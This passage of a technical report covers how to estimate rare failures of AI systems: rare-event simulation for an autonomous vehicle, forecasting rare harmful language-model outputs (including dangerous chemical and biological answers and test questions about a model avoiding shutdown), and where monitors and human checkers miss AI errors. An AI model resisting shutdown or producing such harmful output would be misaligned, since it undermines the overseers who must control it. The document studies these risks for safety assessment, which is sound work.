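| Low sun | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 1,080 | 43.2 |

The weighted total is 53, and 53/10,000 gives the correct 0.53%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 25,000 unweighted runs. The gain in precision is modest because full misses in ordinary light are still rare in the test.

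The method helps far more when one rare circumstance causes nearly all the harm. Suppose the vehicle fails only when someone kneels behind a half-empty pallet in low sun. This happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the vehicle then fails half the time, so the failure probability is 0.005%. Ordinary simulation has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 runs. If the tester instead creates this circumstance in half of the 10,000 runs, about 2,500 runs fail, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the standard error is less than 2% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need 67 million runs for the same precision.

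A badly chosen q can produce a wrong answer that looks precise. If the tester is so worried about low sun that 99.9% of the 10,000 runs contain it, only about ten runs are in ordinary light, each with a weight of 980. About 99% of the time, none of the ten fails and the estimate is 0.43%, with no sign that it leaves out failures in ordinary light. The other 1% of the time, one of them fails and the estimate jumps to about 10%. The average over many repetitions is correct, but the tester will probably run the test only once.

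The distribution q must also give a nonzero probability to every case that can cause a failure. If it never includes sunlight reflecting off a wet windscreen, the estimate will omit those failures, whatever the weights. The weights must be calculated from the real frequencies. If low sun occurs in 4% of encounters rather than the assumed 2%, the true risk is 0.96%, but the estimate will stay near 0.53% however many runs are added with the old weights.

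Testers who don't know which circumstances are dangerous can run a small batch of tests, shift the sampling distribution q towards the cases with the worst outcomes, and repeat. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used adaptive importance sampling to test an entire driving system in simulation, including its deep-learning perception.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

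Splitting is a method that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how many particles get through a thick shield. Instead of changing the probabilities, the tester divides the path to the accident into levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next:

P(accident) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × P(level 3 given level 2) × …

The program runs many simulations and keeps those that reach level 1. It copies them, continues each copy with new random events, and keeps those that reach level 2. It repeats this until some copies reach the accident. If there are six levels and 10% of runs pass each one, the accident has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 23%, if the levels' errors are independent. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million complete runs for the same precision.

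In the vehicle's case, successive misses make natural levels:

0.11 × 0.155 × 0.312 ≈ 0.0053

Each copy keeps the lighting of the run it came from, so low sun becomes more common at each level. The tester doesn't have to know beforehand that low sun matters, as long as the simulator varies the lighting.

Splitting works well when an accident approaches gradually and the tester can measure how close it is. It would have helped less with the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, which had already stopped when its software made it pull over. A measure such as distance to the nearest moving car would not have shown that the dangerous step, pulling over, was still to come. Splitting also works only if some randomness remains after the copies are made. A detector that processes the same images in the same order will give every copy the same result.

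### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as a pedestrian's movements or the noise in a sensor. It receives a penalty if a run ends without a failure, and a larger one if the system wasn't even close. It also receives the logarithm of each disturbance's probability as a reward, so an unlikely disturbance costs more than an ordinary one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the program favours the most probable:

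maximise Σ log P(disturbance at step t)

In the vehicle's simulator, the program should return low sun followed by three misses (probability 0.43%) rather than three misses in ordinary light (0.1%). Engineers can then work on the glare. Without the reward for likely disturbances, the program might instead return a case where a pedestrian sprints sideways into the vehicle's path, which wouldn't help the engineers.

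The search finds only one path, and that path's probability can be far below the total across all paths. Suppose the most likely path to a collision has a probability of one in ten million, while 100,000 other paths each have a probability of one in a billion. Together, the others have a probability of one in 10,000, a thousand times that of the path the program found. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the program may have stopped too early or searched in the wrong place.

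Feng, Sun and colleagues carried out both tasks in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) and found estimation much more complex. The study remains a landmark because it greatly reduced the testing needed and checked its results against ordinary simulation.

To find failures, one study trained a neural network to cause crashes by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated self-driving car. In one crash, three of those vehicles together boxed the car in. This shows that the car can crash in such a situation but not how often real drivers would create it.

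To estimate the crash rate, Feng and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles follow behaviour learned from real traffic data. A network chose only when the most dangerous vehicle nearby should be more likely to make a hostile manoeuvre, and by how much. There is a mathematical reason for this restraint. In a long drive, the weight is a product of one ratio for every decision by every other vehicle:

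W = Π P(manoeuvre) / q(manoeuvre)

If the tester doubles the probability of each of 40 manoeuvres and all 40 occur, the weight is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Weights that vary this widely make an estimate useless. If the tester leaves the probabilities of most decisions unchanged, most of the ratios equal 1.

The network also had very few informative moments to learn from. Feng and colleagues discarded the more than 99% of moments with no realistic prospect of a crash and trained the network on the rest, a method they call dense reinforcement learning.

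In a basic test on 400 metres of two-lane highway, the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run. Estimating that rate to within 30% requires about 30 crashes, which would take 190 million ordinary runs. The new method needed 91,000 runs on average. Its traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often, and the weights corrected the estimated rate for this. Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million ordinary runs, which let them check that the two methods agreed on crash types, impact speeds and near misses.

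They then drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary testing would have needed a calculated 25 million and 21 million tests. I trust these results less because nobody could run the ordinary tests for comparison. If a kind of crash occurs in one in 1,000 of the modified tests, 156 tests would miss it about 86% of the time, even if its weight were large enough to change the estimate. Feng and colleagues saw a related problem in simulation, where training the network in a more conventional way led it to underestimate the crash rate.

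Their method varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles but not the weather, so it would not have found failures caused by low sun. They suggest adding weather later with suitable data.

Generative samplers are a newer way to choose test cases. They learn from failures in a simulator and then produce new cases that are likely to cause failures too. They can represent several distinct kinds of failure at once, while a simple q may cover only one. To estimate a probability, however, the tester needs q(x) for each case to calculate its weight. Some generative models, such as normalising flows, provide this value exactly. Diffusion models, which build each case by removing noise, generally provide it only approximately or with a lot of computation. Without a usable q(x), a sampler is a good way to find failures but not to estimate how often they happen. A generative sampler may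 also keep producing variants of the failures it learned from.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model can answer billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to extrapolate from test sets of this size to billions of queries. Most of them work at Anthropic, whose Claude models they tested.

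Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, p. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. A query that produced a harmless answer may have had a 1% chance of producing a harmful one, or a one-in-a-billion chance. They estimate p by sampling many answers to the same query or, for a specific output, by calculating it directly from the model's token probabilities.

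Next, they convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is a straight-line function of that score. If one query in n scores at least ψ, then

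ln(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose, for example, that a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of the table. As n grows tenfold, −ln p halves, and the straight line implies that it will keep halving with each further tenfold increase.

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
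| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

In a deployment with 100,000 queries, the worst query would produce a harmful answer almost a third of the time, but a developer who saw only the test might regard 0.7% as the worst case.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries generated by another model, they forecast results for up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

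| What they forecast | Gumbel line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a geometric average factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This is an improvement because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

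Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular wording or keyword. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword for the substance. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown. Errors for the highest probability were again small. However, a model's choice between two listed options may differ from what it would do when free to act.

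A harmful answer that is unlikely on any one query can become likely over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. An analyst could do the same calculation for a language model that drafts work orders, after measuring how likely it is to name the wrong valve for each fault report.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because checking a forecast for billions would have been too expensive. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions. But a straight line is reliable only if the same process produces both the ordinary high scores and the extreme ones. Suppose one fault report in 10,000 contains a scanned table that the model nearly always misreads. A test of 1,000 reports will probably contain none, so the ten highest scores would all come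 from reports without such a table, and the line would extend a pattern that leaves out the misread tables.

The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They account for an increase in the number of queries, but not for a change in the mix. In the vehicle's evening shift, the mix of encounters changes, even though their number could stay the same. People who try to misuse a model will also change their queries when the first ones fail.

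### Simulator error and unlisted circumstances

All the simulation methods estimate how often the system fails in the simulator. Suppose the vehicle's simulator makes glare slightly too mild, so the detector misses 40% of frames in low sun instead of 60%. The estimated risk of a full miss is then 0.23%, less than half the true 0.53%. The gap is this large because a full miss requires three missed frames in a row, so the per-frame miss rate is cubed. Importance sampling would reach the same wrong figure sooner and give it a narrow confidence interval.

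Rare-event methods depend most on the parts of a simulator that developers have checked least. They can check simulated ordinary driving against plenty of recordings, but they have few recordings of near collisions in glare. A program that searches for failures will also find flaws in the simulator, such as a pedestrian who passes through a wall. Engineers therefore need to reproduce the important failures with real equipment, using a dummy where a person would be in danger.

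A team can also check a simulator piece by piece. The site team can't stage thousands of full misses with real people, but it can photograph volunteers in low sun beside a parked vehicle. With 1,000 independent photographs, it could measure the miss rate to within about three percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 40% from 60%. It would still need to check separately whether misses in successive frames are independent, as the simulator may assume.

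A simulation-based estimate of harm leaves out any circumstance that nobody put into the simulator. The Uber system in Tempe, for example, made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. If a simulator's designers had made the same omission, the estimate would have left out the risk to those pedestrians, even after a billion simulated miles.

Analysts can at least estimate how often the system will meet something new. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the number of kinds of circumstance that have appeared exactly once in n observations:

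P(next one is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen once / n

Suppose the site team sorts 5,000 recorded encounters by light, weather, clothing and obstacles, and finds 15 combinations that occurred only once. The chance that the next encounter is a new combination is then about 0.3%. This estimate depends on how finely the team sorts, and a team that doesn't record reflections won't count an encounter as new because of them. The estimate also doesn't measure how the detector will perform. If the detector fully missed the person in a tenth of encounters with new combinations, those misses would add 0.03 percentage points to the risk. That is small compared with 0.53%, but it is 300 times a target of one in a million.

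## Output limits, monitors and human supervision in the risk model

An engineer doesn't need to know every circumstance in which a detector fails if the rest of the system makes the failures harmless. Adelard's report for the British nuclear regulator takes this approach because it considers sufficient confidence in an AI component itself very unlikely. The safety argument then mainly concerns the system around the component, and it depends on which of four positions the component has:

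| Position of the AI component | What the assessor has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on safety | No failure leads to a plausible hazard | Planning the canteen's orders |
| Independent of the safety functions | The component can't influence them, directly or through people | Finding patterns in recorded plant data |
| Any output tolerated | The system stays safe whatever the output | Adjusting a control setting within a safe range |
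| Supervised | Something else catches dangerous outputs and makes the system safe | Detecting people for the site vehicle |

The first two positions are harder to establish than they look. A component that only analyses plant records can't shut anything down, but an operator may act on its diagnosis. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, describes a longer path. An AI system studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each shutdown can trip the reactor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reactor trips rise from one to three a year and the protection system fails on one trip in 100,000. The accident frequency triples, although the AI system has no connection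 to the protection system.

### Limits that make any output acceptable

If a limit on the AI component's output keeps the system safe whatever the component produces, the risk calculation doesn't need the component's error rate. The assessor needs only the probability that the limit fails. Adelard's examples include a program that caps the output at a maximum value and a mechanical stop that keeps a valve from opening too far.

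For this argument to hold, the assessor must know the full range of outputs and show that all of it is safe. This is feasible for one valve limited to between 40% and 60% open. With ten settings, there may be too many combinations to check, and some may be dangerous even though each setting is safe by itself. The order of outputs matters too. Valve positions of 40% and 60% may both be safe, but switching between them every second could damage the pipes. Adelard warns that AI outputs can oscillate in response to small disturbances in the input, so the limit may also have to cover the rate of change.

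Output limits do little to catch errors in free text. If a language model drafts work orders, a conventional program can reject any valve number that doesn't exist, but it will accept the number of the wrong valve if that valve is on the plant's list.

Physical constraints can replace knowledge of the outputs, often at a high price. To tolerate any output from its detector, the site vehicle would have to be harmless even if the detector never reported anyone. It could drive in a fenced area without people. Alternatively, it could have a soft bumper that triggers the brakes on contact and gives way by 10 centimetres. A loaded vehicle that slows at 1 m/s² would then have to travel no faster than

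√(2 × 1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45 m/s

instead of 3 m/s, so every trip would take almost seven times as long.

Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe within such limits. The owner still has to show that the AI component does the job better than a conventional one.

Sometimes a conventional program can check an answer that it couldn't have found. For example, an AI component may propose reactor designs that a physics simulation then tests. Adelard considers this acceptable even if most proposals fail, provided the check can identify the good ones. When most proposals are bad, the check must have a very low error rate. If 990 of 1,000 proposals are bad and the check wrongly passes one in every 1,000 bad proposals, it will accept about one bad design along with the ten good ones, so about 9% of the accepted designs will be bad.

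### What monitors catch and miss

Most useful AI components can produce dangerous outputs, so they need supervision. Adelard describes three kinds of automatic monitor, which track the component's surroundings, its internal state or its outputs.

An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the operational design domain. For the site vehicle, this could be a rule that uses the clock and compass to park it when the sun is low. A stricter rule keeps the vehicle parked for more of the time. The figures in the table's first two numeric columns are invented, and the table ignores the encounters in ordinary light that parking also avoids.

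| Rule for parking | Low-sun encounters avoided | Working time parked | Chance of missing a person in all three frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0.53% |
| Loose | 80% | 5% | 0.18% |
| Strict | 95% | 15% | 0.12% |
| Very strict | 99% | 30% | 0.10% |

The very strict rule requires six times as much parking as the loose one but cuts the remaining risk by less than half, because most of that risk comes from ordinary light. All the rules miss conditions that a clock and compass can't detect, such as a dirty lens. A learned monitor such as SafeML could reject unfamiliar images, but it depends on the training data as much as the detector does. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors at present.

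A health monitor checks the AI component for signs of trouble, such as low confidence or an output that changes when the input changes slightly. It misses errors that the component makes consistently and with high confidence. For example, if glare hides a person in the image, the detector may report "nobody" with high confidence, and do the same for every slightly altered copy.

A behaviour monitor checks outputs or actions against fixed limits. Adelard distinguishes a safe region, where the system can't do harm, from an effective region, where the supplier has shown that the system works. Normal operation should stay inside both. But a behaviour monitor can't detect that the system has missed a person, because "nobody ahead" is a normal output and driving on is a normal action.

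A monitor can still give the detector more chances by weighing the load and limiting the speed. A limit of 2.8 m/s shortens the loaded vehicle's stopping distance from 4.5 metres to 3.9. A first detection at 4 metres is then early enough, so the chance of not stopping in time falls from 1.7% to 0.53%. The vehicle loses only 7% of its speed. A real design would need more than this 8-centimetre margin and would have to allow for the delay before the brakes act.

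Every monitor also needs a safe response. The site vehicle can usually stop, but a ship in a narrow channel or an aircraft in flight can't. Adelard expects that tasks that needed AI will rarely have a conventional backup, so the monitor will usually hand over to a person.

### A second detector

The site owner could add a second detector and make the vehicle brake if either one reports a person. In tests, the second detector misses 5% of people over a whole encounter. If its misses were independent of the first detector's, both would miss the same person in

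0.0053 × 0.05 ≈ 0.027%

of encounters. But suppose it misses 50% of the people whom the first detector misses. The correct result is

0.0053 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27%

or ten times as high. The second detector halves the risk instead of dividing it by 20.

Lighting alone can produce these figures. If the second detector misses 60% of people in low sun and 3.9% in ordinary light, it misses 5% overall. Low sun accounts for 82% of the first detector's full misses, so most of the encounters in which the owner relies on the second detector happen in low sun.

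An ordinary test of the second detector will measure only the 5%. To measure the 50%, the owner has to collect encounters that the first detector missed, which make up about five in every 1,000. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes nearly 100 such misses, or about 18,000 encounters. Staged tests in low sun would be quicker but would cover only the shared weakness the owner already suspects.

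A less accurate detector may therefore be the better choice. Suppose a laser scanner misses 10% of people, twice as many as the second camera system, but works equally well in any light and shares no other weakness with the first detector. The scanner and the first detector then both miss the same person in 0.053% of encounters, a fifth of the rate with the second camera system.

Developers can't count on getting this kind of diversity by training the same model again. Adelard notes that changing the order of the training data or using a different subset has unpredictable effects. Two versions will also share any error in their requirements or labels. If nobody labelled crouching people in the training images, both may fail to detect someone tying a shoelace.

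### Barriers in a bow-tie diagram

Companies with many safeguards often draw them in a bow-tie diagram. The unwanted event, such as a gas leak, is in the middle. Its possible causes are on the left, along with the barriers meant to prevent it. Its possible consequences are on the right, along with the barriers meant to limit them. The left half resembles a fault tree and the right half an event tree. Analysts can add probabilities to the diagram, but they don't have to.

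In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) use bow-tie diagrams to place AI in the safety management of Equinor, the Norwegian energy company where they work. They distinguish technical barriers, such as an automatic shutdown valve, from operational barriers, which are safety-critical tasks that people carry out. An AI application can itself be a technical barrier, for example if it shuts down equipment. It can also affect how well another barrier works, by checking the condition of equipment or by helping operators work out what is wrong when many alarms go off at once.

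An AI application that acts as a barrier gets its own branch in the event tree. One that influences other barriers changes their failure probabilities, and it can change several at once. In an invented example, one operator has to isolate the pipe after a gas leak and another has to start the water spray, and an accident follows if both fail. Without help, each fails 10% of the time. The company then gives both operators the same AI diagnosis, which is right in 90% of leaks.

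| | No AI diagnosis | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator fails | 10% | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Both operators fail | 1% | 0.25% | 16% | 1.8% |

The AI application makes each barrier more reliable but nearly doubles the chance that both fail, because a wrong diagnosis misleads both operators. Giving the diagnosis to only one operator would lower that chance to 0.085 × 0.1 = 0.85%. An assessor who rated each barrier separately would have recommended giving the diagnosis to both operators.

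The diagnosis may also be less accurate during accidents than in a test on everyday data. Ringstad and colleagues point out that plants have plenty of data on normal operation but little on incidents. If the diagnosis is wrong in 40% of real leaks, both operators fail in 6.6% of them.

Ringstad and colleagues list further ways in which AI can weaken a barrier, including loss of skill among operators and confusion about who is responsible. Their framework focuses on how AI affects the barriers of a particular installation, which is more useful than an accuracy figure from a laboratory. It doesn't yet include practical tools for estimating the size of the effect, and they acknowledge that developing these needs more work.

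### How often people catch AI errors

To include a human checker in an event tree, an analyst needs the probability that the checker catches an error the AI component has made. The checker's accuracy without AI is a poor substitute, because a wrong suggestion can change the checker's judgement.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested rating was wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main test. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced group did so 45.5% of the time and the least experienced 19.8%.

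An event tree for 1,000 images shows how to use these rates. It assumes that the AI system's suggestion is wrong for 5% of images.

| Suggested rating | Radiologist's rating | Most experienced | Least experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 782 | 757 |
| Right | Wrong | 168 | 193 |
| Wrong | Right | 23 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 27 | 40 |

An analyst who assumed 80% accuracy regardless of the suggestion would expect only 10 images in the last row. The second row is easy to forget because a simple tree with a human barrier assumes that people can only improve on the AI system's output. Here they also depart from many correct suggestions. The table counts wrong ratings rather than harm, and because the scale has several categories, a wrong rating may not change a patient's treatment.

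In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. One group got unaltered advice from ChatGPT, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3% respectively. If they did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group scored about 62% on the altered ones. This suggests that training didn't fully protect the doctors, though 62% isn't the rate at which they caught the errors, because a doctor can earn part of the score without reaching the right diagnosis.

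Neither result transfers directly to a control room, because both experiments contained many more errors than a good product would make, and people probably watch less carefully when errors are rare. Suppose a better AI component makes errors in 1% of cases instead of 5%, but the people checking it now catch 20% of them instead of 60%. Uncaught errors fall from 2% to 0.8% of cases, which is a factor of 2.5, while the component's error rate falls by a factor of 5.

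According to Adelard, operators may misplace their trust in a component because they learned to trust it on easy cases, or before its surroundings changed. They may also come to trust a component too little, and ignore a real alarm from a sensor that has given too many false ones.

If a person decides first and the AI component then raises an alert when it disagrees, the component's suggestion can't influence the person's first decision. Adelard proposes this arrangement for complex or monotonous tasks. It takes as much human time as working without AI, so it improves safety but doesn't save labour. The same cases may also be hard for both the person and the component. For example, a supervisor who watches the site vehicle's camera feed will get the same glare in the images as the detector.

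Adelard considers it most realistic for a person to approve all or key AI decisions in nuclear plants. When decisions are too fast for approval, a person can at most watch and intervene. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats that intervention as a hazard of its own and uses STPA to find ways a handover can go wrong. The machine's request for help may come too late, or the person may take over without knowing the state of the plant.

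They cite a 2010 incident at the American plant Arkansas Nuclear One. Operators didn't finish switching the control rods from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The incident didn't involve AI, but an AI controller would need the same kind of handover.

An event tree should therefore divide "the operator takes over" into steps. If the machine asks in time in 95% of cases, the operator notices 95% of those requests, and 90% of the attempts that follow succeed, the handover works in

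0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 81%

of cases. Each figure has to be conditional on the success of the step before it. An operator who gets the request with ten seconds to spare will succeed less often than one who gets three minutes, so the tree may need separate branches for early and late requests.

### Grading systems instead of modelling them

Some assessments assign a grade instead of calculating probabilities. Two versions of the site vehicle show what different grading schemes can detect. One version brakes at the first detection and fails to stop in time in 0.53% of cases. The other waits for two detections in a row and fails in 12.2%.

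CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. This gives four regions:

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: people can check the output first, and the check has to be robust | Region 4: there may be no time to check, so the AI has to work or another system has to limit the harm |
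| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: more freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time to correct faults |

A regulator can use the grid to decide where to look hardest and whether human checking is a realistic safeguard. Both versions of the site vehicle fall into region 4, so the grid can't distinguish between them. The regulators don't claim that the grid quantifies risk, and they write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. That statement is too broad for a detector whose misses a site can count, but it is fair for the very low failure rates that nuclear safety functions require.

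The paper seems to have had no successor as of October 2026. NRC's overview of its international work still lists the 2024 paper for the three-country group, along with a separate project with France and Germany on language processing for regulators. Other recent work consists of trials. The British regulator, ONR (2026), reported in May on a seven-month exercise with industry covering computer vision and data classification. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a multinational exercise on AI for detecting anomalies in live plant data.

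Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) builds on the regulators' grid by adding whether monitors or people can detect a failure. A failure with a minor effect on safety gets a low grade if it is easy to detect and a medium one if it isn't. A failure with a significant effect gets a medium grade if it is easy to detect and a high one if it isn't. Detection is important for AI errors because a plausible wrong answer can stay in use for a long time. The scheme deliberately leaves out how often failures happen, because this may be hard to determine for AI and can change with retraining. The two versions of the vehicle again get the same grade.

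DNV's modular approach divides the assessment by module. Each module has constraints, and the assessor shows that the whole system is safe if every module meets them. For the vehicle, the brakes might have to stop it within 4 metres, and the detector and braking rule together might have to trigger them in time in 99% of encounters. The assessor can distinguish the two versions if a constraint contains a number, as this one does. The owner can also replace the brakes without repeating the detector's tests.

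The approach is weak where components' errors depend on each other and no constraint covers that dependence. For example, two detectors can each meet a limit of 5% missed people and still miss many of the same people. The assessor would need a further constraint on how often both miss the same person, which neither supplier can test alone.

A ranking compares systems with one another instead of placing each in a category. In *AI systems in the energy sector* (2026), Heymann, Huang and colleagues ranked six AI systems for electricity transmission. They asked yes/no questions about each system, on topics such as privacy, explainability and the harm a failure could cause, and weighted the questions to reflect the priorities of companies and regulators. They then compared every pair of systems on every question, using a method called PROMETHEE II.

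With yes/no answers and the method's simplest preference rule, the pairwise comparison gives the same order as adding up the weights of each system's risky answers. If T is a system's total and n is the number of systems, its score is

n / (n − 1) × (T − average T)

Heymann and colleagues also varied the weights at random and report a chance below 20% that two of the six systems would move by one place. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on the exact weights, but it doesn't test whether the answers are right or whether the questions cover the main risks.

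A ranking helps a company or regulator decide which system to examine first. It can't show whether the top system is too dangerous or the bottom one safe enough. Heymann and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply stricter requirements above a certain score, but these scores depend on which other systems are compared. Suppose three systems have totals of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives the middle one a score of 0. If the regulator adds a fourth system with a total of 0.1, the middle one's score rises to 0.13, although the system itself hasn't changed. If the threshold were 0.1, the owner of that system would face stricter requirements because a safer system had been added to the comparison.

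## When the AI system chooses the next step itself

In the systems described so far, engineers decided in advance where the AI component's output goes. The site vehicle's detector sends its result to the braking controller and can't send it anywhere else. A language-model agent, by contrast, is a language model connected to software tools, and it decides after each step which tool to use next. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write this as

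aₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | g, τₜ)

The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π, which depends on the goal g and the trace τₜ, the record of all its actions and observations up to step t. The AI component's output therefore partly determines the control flow.

Suppose a plant uses an agent to plan maintenance. The agent has twelve tools, including ones for reading alarms, searching manuals, and issuing and closing work orders. A ten-step job can take 12¹⁰ (about 62 billion) different routes, even before counting the different inputs the agent can give each tool. An engineer who has listed all the tools still can't draw the full event tree.

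Many of these routes lead to the same result, and limits on what the system may do rule out others. Even permitted actions can be dangerous in the wrong order. For example, closing a work order is harmless once the job is done, but dangerous while a technician still has the pipe open.

### A hundred steps at 99%

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each of n steps succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step spoils the task:

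P(success) = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, it succeeds at a task of n = 100 steps 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time at the same task, it could make an average of only about one error in 950 steps.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a related model for chains of reasoning, with correct states, error states and a worst-case error probability per step. Its example is a 12-step answer to a regulatory question, with an error probability of 3%. If every step had that error probability, all twelve would be correct 0.97¹² ≈ 69% of the time. The paper treats how well this model fits real reasoning as an empirical question.

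One doubtful assumption is that all steps are equally hard. The agent's average failure rate is 1% of steps throughout the table, but the errors fall in different places.

| Where the errors fall | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Evenly across all steps and tasks | 37% |
| In ten hard steps of each task, which fail 10% of the time | 35% |
| Mostly in half of the tasks (1.9% of steps, against 0.1% in the other half) | 53% |

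Concentrating the errors in a few hard steps barely changes the overall success rate, but it makes checking those steps much more effective. If a person checks the ten hard steps and catches 80% of the errors there, the success rate rises from 35% to 82%. If all steps were equally hard, checking any ten of them would raise it only from 37% to 40%.

Concentrating the errors in certain tasks raises the success rate, because many errors then occur in tasks that would have failed anyway. Correlated misses made the outcome worse for the site vehicle because the detector had to miss the person in all three frames to cause harm, whereas a single failed step is enough to make the agent's task fail. The 53% success rate is an average of 90% for the easy tasks and 15% for the hard ones, so if a plant gives the agent mostly hard tasks, the rate will be close to 15%.

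### Errors that the agent corrects

The formula also assumes that agents never correct themselves. Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents that browsed websites and worked in desktop programs. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

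The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, without outside help. On desktop tasks, the recovery rates for three models were 46%, 61% and 66%. GPT-5 recovered from 33% of its errors on web tasks, but its traces contained no screenshots, so annotators had less evidence for recognising a recovery. Two language models labelled the errors first. Three researchers then checked every label, but they could see the models' answers, which may have influenced them.

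If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps, recovering from 52% of those errors raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 62%. This assumes that the recoveries are independent and that the agent has time for the extra steps.

For the maintenance planner, a recovery also has to come early enough. An agent can leave a wrong web page harmlessly, but it can cancel a wrong work order only until somebody acts on it. If it corrects half of its wrong orders, and 60% of those corrections arrive before the technician starts work, self-correction prevents 30% of the errors from reaching the pipe.

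A supervisor who learns of an error has to decide whether to step in or wait. Duan and colleagues built a method that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. On desktop tasks, it scored on average 9% higher, in relative terms, than the best existing method. However, something else has to detect the error first, and a prediction that the agent will recover is a poor reason to wait if the next action could injure someone.

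Errors can also persist after the task ends. If the planner saves a wrong valve number in the plant's records, it may treat that number as fact when it reads the records next month. A study of single traces would count only the first error, and a test that resets the records after each run would never reveal the later one.

### How errors spread in agent workflows

Companies often divide a task among several agents, such as one to plan, one to carry out the plan and one to check the result. The fourteen failure modes mentioned earlier come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). Experts developed the list from 150 traces, and annotators agreed closely. The full dataset has more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, covering coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

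| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
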